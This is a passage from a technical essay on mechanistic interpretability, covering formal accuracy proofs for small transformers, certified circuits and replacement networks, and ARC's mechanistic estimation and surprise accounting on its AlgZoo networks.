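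The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ lists, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. For lists of 20 numbers, this would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3.

A much cheaper proof checks only lists with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. To see why this is enough, pick any wrong answer and let $v_x$ be how much attending to x raises that answer's logit relative to the right one's. Suppose two places in the list hold different numbers, x and y. The head then gives the wrong answer a lead of

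$$s_{xy} = \frac{C + v_xe^{a_x} + v_ye^{a_y}}{D + e^{a_x} + e^{a_y}},$$

where $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the attention scores, and C and D come from the rest of the list. If both places held x, the numerator would be $C + 2v_xe^{a_x}$ and the denominator $D + 2e^{a_x}$, and similarly for y. The numerator of $s_{xy}$ is the average of those two numerators, and its denominator is the average of the two denominators. It follows that $s_{xy}$ lies between $s_{xx}$ and $s_{yy}$, so the wrong answer can't win on the mixed list if it loses on both of the others. For example, a network that is right on [30, 30, 50, 20] and [41, 41, 50, 20] must also be right on [30, 41, 50, 20].

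This version of the argument ignores the small effects of position. Gross and colleagues extend it to attention scores that depend on position, and they assume the worst case for what each position adds to the output. This leaves about 179,000 combinations to check. They call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof computes the QK and OV tables once and reuses them, which reduces the computation to 2²⁵ operations. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the same method guarantees 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes.

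A still cheaper proof can't consider every combination of maximum, last number and third number. This is where the size direction becomes useful. Attending to the maximum usually puts it at least 7 ahead of every other answer, while attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. If the other three numbers are g below the maximum, their combined pull, relative to the maximum's 7, is at most

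$$\frac{3\times 43}{3.44^{\,g}}.$$

This is 10.9 when g = 2 and 3.2 when g = 3. So when the maximum leads by at least 3, the proof usually doesn't depend on which smaller numbers are in the list. The required lead is usually between 1 and 5, and the proof counts every list with a smaller lead as wrong. In the network studied most closely, this step counts about 6.9% of lists as wrong.

Bounding parts of the network separately weakens the proof's guarantee further. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives 0 − 10 = −10, because the first minimum occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

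| Proof | Operations | Unexplained values | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Rank-one approximation of the QK table | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | 2²² | 2¹² | 28.4% |
| Simple approximations of the QK table and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
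| The same, with cruder bounds on the remainders | 2²² | 2¹³ | 0.0003% |
| Cheapest bounds for the QK table and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

The unexplained values are the numbers a proof has to fill in by checking. The first proof treats the network as an unknown table with 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ values in total. The guarantee of 0.0003% covers about 57 lists, presumably lists of four identical numbers, on which attention can't go to the wrong number.

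The proofs in the lower rows save little computation because the vocabulary is so small. Their advantage would grow with a larger vocabulary, but only up to a point, because all these proofs still compute the whole OV table. Although "the head copies" is a short description, Gross and colleagues found no similarly short way to verify it.

### What a tighter bound says about the explanation

Suppose two networks both rely on the size direction, but one has a larger remainder in its QK table. A proof that uses only the size direction takes the same amount of computation for both. For the network with the larger remainder, though, the proof must allow for a larger error in the attention scores. It therefore covers fewer lists, because the maximum needs a larger lead over the other numbers. The bound is tighter when the rank-one description is more faithful.

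Gross and colleagues tested this across their 151 networks, measuring faithfulness by the ratio of the strength of the first part of the QK table to that of the second. The ratio averaged 620. In one family of proofs, an increase of 100 in the ratio went with a guarantee about 2 percentage points closer to the true accuracy, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation. In networks for longer lists, it accounted for 22% to 42%, so the ratio only partly predicts how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy.

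The pattern reverses when the proofs differ in length, with shorter proofs using more of the mechanism but guaranteeing less accuracy, because each shortcut discards some detail. Bounds are therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when their proofs are about the same length.

The guarantee is for accuracy over all lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, each equally likely. The cubic proof would work for any accurate network of this design whose errors stayed small under the proof's assumptions, even one that did not give more attention to larger numbers. Its 95.3% is therefore weak evidence for the size direction. The lower figure, 67.5%, is better evidence because that proof replaces the QK table with the size direction and assumes the worst about the remainder. It shows that the size direction and the OV table are enough to get about two thirds of lists right.

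Even when a proof gives a high bound on accuracy, another account of the mechanism might give an equally good proof. The group-multiplication proofs showed that a low bound doesn't refute an account. The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of rounding to future work.

### Small errors that a proof must add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the remainder left after removing the size direction. The QK table is the product of four matrices, two from the embedding and two from the attention head. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each, leaving matrices that look like random noise. Their product changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. One unit of size changes that difference by about 7, so the error is equivalent to making a number look at most about a quarter of a unit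 larger or smaller.

Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices. A shorter proof must avoid this, so it can't establish how far the errors cancel. If 32 numbers are each 1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 6 in size, but a proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for 32. Multiplying four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case can be well over a hundred times the typical one.

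| How the proof bounds the error | Largest possible error | In units of size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two groups, then bound the product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
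| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With the last bound, the proof couldn't rule out that the head attends more to the number 0 than to the number 63. Using the bound of 97 in place of the two-group method cuts the guarantee for this network from 63.5% to 29.3%. A drop of this size makes sense because, with an error of 14 units and the lead of about 3 that copying needs, the maximum must lead by about 17, which happens in only about three lists in ten.

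The remainder may not be pure noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced its entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest error was about 1.31, so the actual value of 1.85 is unusually high. The errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum tends to exceed the other numbers by more when it is large, so noise does less harm there.

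Some of the remainder might therefore have an explanation that would shorten the proof. But Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason why random errors don't build up, in which case better interpretation wouldn't help. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The mechanistic estimates in the next section take this approach.

### Extending proofs to a ReLU layer

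The Max-of-K transformers have no ReLU units. Yip and colleagues took on that part of the problem in their modular-addition network, whose ReLU layer approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, one per unit. Each rectangle takes its height from the curve at one angle, $\phi_i$. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from that angle the height is wrong by at most 2d. Adding up these errors gives

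$$\text{error} \le 2\sum_i\int_{\text{rectangle } i}|\phi-\phi_i|\,d\phi.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the inputs a and b or the candidate answer c, so a single pass through the units gives a bound that holds for all values of a, b and c. Yip and colleagues add an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases.

The resulting bounds of 48% to 70% far exceed the real errors because the sum counts every rectangle's error as having the same sign. In practice, rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. The problem of compounding errors therefore also arises within a single layer.

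Yip and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 100 networks in which every unit's input and output frequencies matched, which gave 358 network-frequency pairs. In 295 of these pairs, the real errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound across those 295 was 47% of a naive bound.

The result establishes that, for every pair of numbers below 59, the part of the layer that takes absolute values stays within a stated distance of doubling an angle. This comes closer than an accuracy bound to proving that the network carries out a step of an algorithm. However, it doesn't guarantee anything about the network's answers, because the error it allows, 48% to 70%, could be large enough to make the network choose a wrong answer.

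### Certified circuits in image networks

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied a neural network verifier to circuits in networks that classify images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. A verifier is a program that searches for an input that breaks a stated property or proves that none exists. They join the full network to a copy of the circuit, feed both the same image, and use the verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. A proof that they can't covers every image within a small distance of the chosen ones, including images nobody has tested.

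The search for a circuit starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier still certifies the result. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that checks agreement only on sampled images. The robustness figures in the table show how often the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole region.

| Images | Sampled search: size | Robust | Time | Certified search: size | Robust | Time |
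|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, so the drawback of certification is mainly the extra time it takes. The low figures for the sampled search are a reason to be cautious about ordinary circuit analysis, which usually relies on such samples.

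These tests set all components outside the circuit to zero. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against any values the other components could take for images in the region. Circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their averages passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases.

Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to have no unnecessary parts. In their toy example, the network's output always equals its second input, $x_2$. Three of its components compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them with XOR, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves one that still works. They prove that, under certain conditions, their search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it.

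More than one circuit can meet even this stricter standard. In the same example, the component that computes $x_2$ is enough by itself, but so is a pair of components that compute $x_1$ and $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. Neither component of the pair can be removed, yet the pair reaches the answer by a different calculation. The certificates therefore show that a circuit agrees with the full network near the chosen images, but not that the answers are correct or which algorithm the circuit performs.

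### Certified replacements in language models

Explanations of language models often rely on replacement networks with a few active features that people can label, like the one in Goodfire's GPT-2 study. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether the same features stay active when the wording changes slightly. In one example, the word "culture" activates features about growing a pathogen. Replacing another word in the sentence with a synonym changes the strongest features to ones about workplace culture, even though the meaning hardly changes.

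Researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after changes to the input's wording in five families of models. In one GPT-2 replacement network, changing a single word left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 in place in the worst layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2. Some of this difference may come from the original model's response to the new wording rather than from a flaw in the replacement. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of the single-word cases.

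To isolate the replacement's share of the problem, Ladner and Althoff bound the largest difference between a layer and its replacement:

$$\lVert \mathrm{layer}(h)-\mathrm{replacement}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{for every } h \text{ in a region } H.$$

The double bars mean the largest error in any single activation. The region H contains the layer's activations for a sentence and sampled variants of it, and everything between them. A verifier gives an upper bound on the smallest δ that works, and a search for bad cases gives a lower bound.

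In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers, so the replacements do become less accurate there, and a weak verifier can't account for all of the growth. Training one replacement network to reduce the certified error lowered the upper limit by about 90% and left an average of only 13.9 features active. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that they stay in the top 20 at every point in the region.

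The guarantee applies to one layer at a time and doesn't yet cover every set of activations that the changed sentences could produce after passing through the earlier layers. Ladner and Althoff propose linking the layers by showing that each layer's possible outputs fall inside the region certified for the next. For the GPT-2 replacement network at layer 6, the certified region is still about five times too small.

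These proofs show that a replacement's numerical output stays close to the layer's within a region around a given sentence. They don't show that the model is accurate, that it implements a particular algorithm, or that people have labeled the features correctly. A close replacement may still lack a feature that matters.

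## Measuring how much of the network remains unexplained

A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) prefers to make an estimate that assumes the unexplained parts have no special structure, and to revise it when someone finds some. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are 0, but treating them as random gives that estimate.

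Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this idea to the Max-of-K transformer. The calculation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are. Unlike a proved lower bound, however, the estimate could be higher than the true accuracy.

In January 2026, ARC made such mechanistic estimates its standard for explaining why a trained network performs well. As a test, ARC published AlgZoo, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but has not succeeded.

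### Deducing an accuracy instead of sampling it

Suppose a rough analysis of a network's weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs we try. Sampling would now give an estimated average of 1. The mechanistic estimate in ARC's *Competing with sampling* counts those hundred inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, because nothing in the analysis links the inputs we tried to the rest. To raise the estimate to 1, we would need to find a reason in the weights why the output is always 1.

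A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before any analysis. ARC therefore judges estimates by their squared error for a given amount of computation, and uses random sampling as the baseline. If a network's accuracy is p, the expected squared error after N random inputs is p(1 − p)/N. For the 432-weight network, p is 0.953, so 10,000 inputs give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Each input takes 2,880 multiplications, so all 10,000 take about 29 million. A mechanistic method matches sampling if it is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

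ARC conjectures that a method of this kind exists for every network design. Let θ be the weights, π an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, and G the method that turns them into an estimate. In the time that 1/ε² runs of the network M would take, up to a constant factor, G should achieve

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

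The right-hand side is the squared error of sampling. The input has two parts, c and x, and G must estimate the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c. ARC added c because, without it, π could contain the network's average output and G could copy it. An explanation of fixed length can't list the answers for every c.

Sampling is hard to improve on for estimating ordinary accuracies, but it is impractical for rare events. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

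### Counting surprise in bits

We can't tell from the squared error when an explanation is complete. To judge that, ARC uses the count of bits described earlier, which it calls surprise accounting. Checking a fact that was as likely to be false as true adds one bit to the count.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

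| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs true three quarters of the time, so noticing that the last gate is an OR makes each output less surprising. Noticing the NOT gates alone barely lowers the total surprise, but the NOT, AND and OR gates together show that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so the final OR must output true. ARC generated one half at random and built the other as its negation, so it had no reason to expect a better explanation.

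By the same rule, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. The method resembles choosing the model with the shortest description, but its purpose is to explain why a particular network produces its outputs. As ARC notes in the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the simplest model of this circuit's outputs always outputs true, which doesn't explain why the circuit does so.

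### Ten weights

ARC's smallest worked case in AlgZoo is the two-unit recurrent network that finds the second-largest of two numbers. The handmade version described earlier also works for negative numbers. On (−1, 2), the state after the first number is (0, 1). After the second number, the units hold ReLU(0 + 1 + 2) = 3 and ReLU(0 − 1 − 2) = 0. The logits are 3 and −3, so the network outputs the first position, where the −1 is. With these weights, the second logit minus the first is always 2(x₀ − x₁), which is −6 here, so the network is right whenever the numbers differ.

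The trained network's weights have the same signs, but their sizes are not so neat. The difference between its logits still has the form

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

with both coefficients positive, but the coefficients depend on which units are active. If we plot x₀ against x₁, this gives six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, the signs and the larger of the two coefficients are enough to guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There the coefficients must be almost equal, and ARC found that they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

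If $a_0$ were larger than $a_1$ by that amount, the network would wrongly treat 1 as larger than 1.0003. The line where its answer changes would have a slope of about 1.0005 instead of 1, which turns it by 1/4,096 of a radian. The wrong answers lie between the two lines, on both sides of the origin, so they cover 1/2,048 of a radian altogether. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which is equally dense in every direction, so the error rate is

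$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach similar precision, while the calculation takes a few operations.

The surprise adds up as follows:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
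| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two wedges | 22 |
| The gap between the estimate and the real accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly applied about 40 bits of optimisation. Most of those bits come from the coefficients being nearly equal, which was probably necessary for such a low error rate. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how much optimisation took place.

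### Thirty-two weights

The next network has four hidden units and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every case is already unattractive at this size. Each unit can be active or inactive at each step, so the two-unit network has at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns, six of which occur. The maximum is 2¹² = 4,096 for the four-unit network and 2¹⁶⁰ for the 432-weight network, which has 16 units and reads ten numbers. Many of these patterns may never occur, but checking those that do is impractical for the 432-weight network.

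Symmetry reduces the number of cases we have to check. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the handmade two-unit network swaps the two units' activations and flips the signs of both logits. Checking three of the six wedges therefore settles the other three, which saves computation and bits. In a trained network the symmetries are only approximate, so the results for one case apply to its mirror image with some error.

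ARC made two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, using different approximate symmetries of the network and different amounts of computation. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC added random noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the resulting networks. The method roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure than it is about the two-unit network. ARC also used the analysis to build an improved network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

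### Four hundred and thirty-two weights

The 432-weight network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC looked for units whose behaviour it could read from the weights. After rescaling, five of the 16 units approximately follow these rules, where x is the number the network is reading and a prime marks the new activation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_2' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4), & h_4' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4),\\
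h_6' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-x), & h_7' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4-x),\\
h_1' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4+h_6-h_7-x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The activations of units 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. After the network reads a new number x, unit 2 holds the old maximum, m, and unit 4 holds ReLU(x − m), which is the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is then m + ReLU(x − m), the larger of m and x.

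The other three units compare the newest number with a maximum. Unit 7 uses the maximum of everything so far. Unit 6 leaves out the number just before the newest, because unit 2 has not yet taken it in. Unit 1 uses the difference between units 6 and 7 to leave out the number two places before the newest. On the numbers 3, 8, 5 and 6, the rules give:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 (nothing left out) | Unit 6 (leaves out previous number) | Unit 1 (leaves out the one before that) |
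|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, unit 7 holds 2 because the maximum, 8, is 2 above the newest number, 6. Unit 1 leaves out the 8 and holds 0, so the largest remaining number is 6. Leaving out any other number doesn't change the maximum. A full set of these leave-one-out maximums would therefore give the largest number's position and the second-largest number's value, but the network must still compute the second-largest number's position.

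ARC hand-built a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. The formulas start every maximum from 0, so they miss the second-largest number when it is negative. It is negative in about 1.1% of random sequences (11 in 1,024), which may be the main cause of the network's errors.

ARC has shown that the trained network computes leave-one-out maximums only approximately, and for only a few units. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that are harder to read. The handmade network has more units than the trained network, and ARC has not matched most of the trained units to parts of the handmade one. The approximation errors grow for the more complicated units, and ARC has not worked out how they affect the answers. If we used the handmade network as our explanation, we would predict an error rate of 1%. The real rate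 is 4.7%, so most of the errors would remain unexplained.

ARC's open challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC expects a solution to analyze individual units and use symmetries, mostly through an automatic procedure. ARC would consider even matching sampling a major breakthrough, and a full understanding, measured in bits, would be harder still.

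### Readers' attempts

Two readers soon posted partial explanations in the comments on ARC's announcement. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted the input each receives from the other units with the formula

$$a(\delta)\,M + b(\delta)\,\max(S, 0),$$

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest and δ is how long ago the largest appeared. The fit had an R² of 0.992 overall, but closer to 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

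The fit agrees with ARC's analysis. A leave-one-out maximum equals M unless the number left out is the largest, in which case it equals S, or 0 if S is negative. The coefficients for unit 1 should therefore change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when it leaves out the largest number. The reader had not examined many of the other units and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

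In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter the size, encodes whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Keane also found that the pattern of active units is fairly stable after a large input. With that pattern fixed, the remaining steps combine into one table of weights, which can be studied without following each ReLU.

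ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close and asked for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. This would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activations. The request matters because Keane had simplified the problem by setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. The network's 4.7% error rate on the original problem must therefore involve the other eight numbers, so an account of how it handles two numbers could be right and still explain none of its mistakes.

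### Progress during 2026

ARC's clearest success in 2026 concerns a different kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a stack of ReLU-like layers without attention or recurrence. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies MLPs whose weights are random, as they are before training. As ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, the method estimates a wide network's average output without running the network, and is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

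The method passes summary statistics from layer to layer, starting with averages, variances and covariances and continuing with measures of how three or more activations vary together. The covariances matter because activations often depend on each other. For example, if x is a standard normal input, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If we treated them as independent, we would estimate the variance of their sum as 0.68. But only one of them can be active at a time, so their covariance is −0.16 and the true variance is 0.36. The error from ignoring the covariance would then affect the estimates for the next layer.

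AlgZoo's networks are much harder to analyze. Training can create structure that random weights lack, and a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than these, because interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance.

In June 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Entrants receive a network's weights and a fixed amount of computation, and must predict the average activation of each hidden unit. They may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both. The rules in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* also allow them to use language models to develop their methods. A winning method could still fail on a trained recurrent network.

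In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced his return as ARC's executive director that summer. ARC said in the comments that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be "a huge milestone".

Another commenter there reported that they had already done this for the 432-weight network with a tool called ATLAS. According to a summary by Anthropic's model Fable, the network errs only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close together. The summary gives the accuracy computed from the weights as 0.953019, identical to the figure from sampling.

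That match is a reason for doubt, because an independent sampled figure would need about 180 billion random sequences to be reliable to six decimal places. It seems more likely that the tool sorted the errors on one set of sequences by type, in which case the types would add up to the total automatically. That breakdown could still be a useful description of the network's mistakes, but it would not be an estimate deduced from the weights. The code was private, so readers couldn't check this.

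### Whether predicting accuracy is explaining

ARC's standard does not require anyone to name an algorithm that the network implements. ARC expects an explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language, and says it could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A separate algorithm would take the explanation as input and produce the estimates.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC was asked what this would mean for a chess program. It answered that an explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out, and should help find positions where the program fails. In games where the program isn't trying to win, the explanation would give a lower chance of winning but would never include the fact that the program isn't trying. An explanation of Leela's policy network could therefore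 meet ARC's standard without showing whether the network searches.

So accuracy estimates and hypotheses about the algorithm can't replace each other, but an estimate is a strong check on a hypothesis. If leave-one-out maximums were the whole mechanism of the 432-weight network, we should be able to deduce from them its 95.3% accuracy and the errors it makes when we add noise to its weights. If we can't, the hypothesis is incomplete, and the gap gives a rough idea of how incomplete. Passing the check doesn't prove the hypothesis, because two different mechanisms could have the same accuracy.

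The count in bits depends partly on assumptions that the analyst chooses. In the comments on its article on surprise accounting, ARC acknowledges that the OR gate counted as one bit only because ARC considered just AND and OR gates. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would have counted as two. The 40 bits for the two-unit network depend on similar choices, such as treating a weight's magnitude as equally likely to be above or below 1. ARC says that how to choose these assumptions is unresolved. The count seems useful for comparing explanations that share assumptions, but less useful for deciding whether one of them is complete.

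### Full or partial understanding

The standard may also be too demanding. Estimating the 432-weight network's accuracy by sampling takes 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second, while ARC regards matching the result by deduction as a formidable research problem. There is no reason to attempt the deduction if the aim is only to know the accuracy.

ARC also wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling, and to predict when a network will stop working on unfamiliar inputs. It argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Because language models can easily perform AlgZoo's tasks, ARC considers understanding AlgZoo's small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

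Christiano says that argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

The pragmatic reply is that many uses don't require a full explanation. The researchers who studied the Sokoban network could redirect the player without labelling every channel, and a push along one direction recovered most of the puzzles the chess network had forgotten. Both interventions worked without anyone first deducing the network's accuracy. For uses like these, the right test is whether the intervention works on new cases, and a count of unexplained bits would add little.

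Partial understanding is riskier for claims that something almost never happens. An account that covers 99.9% of a network's behaviour might miss the mechanism behind a one-in-a-million failure. ARC's approach is most attractive for such claims, but it doesn't always need a full explanation. Someone who had read only the last two layers of Jane Street's puzzle network could treat the 16 bytes those layers check as random and estimate the chance that the network outputs 1 as 2⁻¹²⁸. They would need to revise the estimate if they found that the earlier layers made a match more likely.
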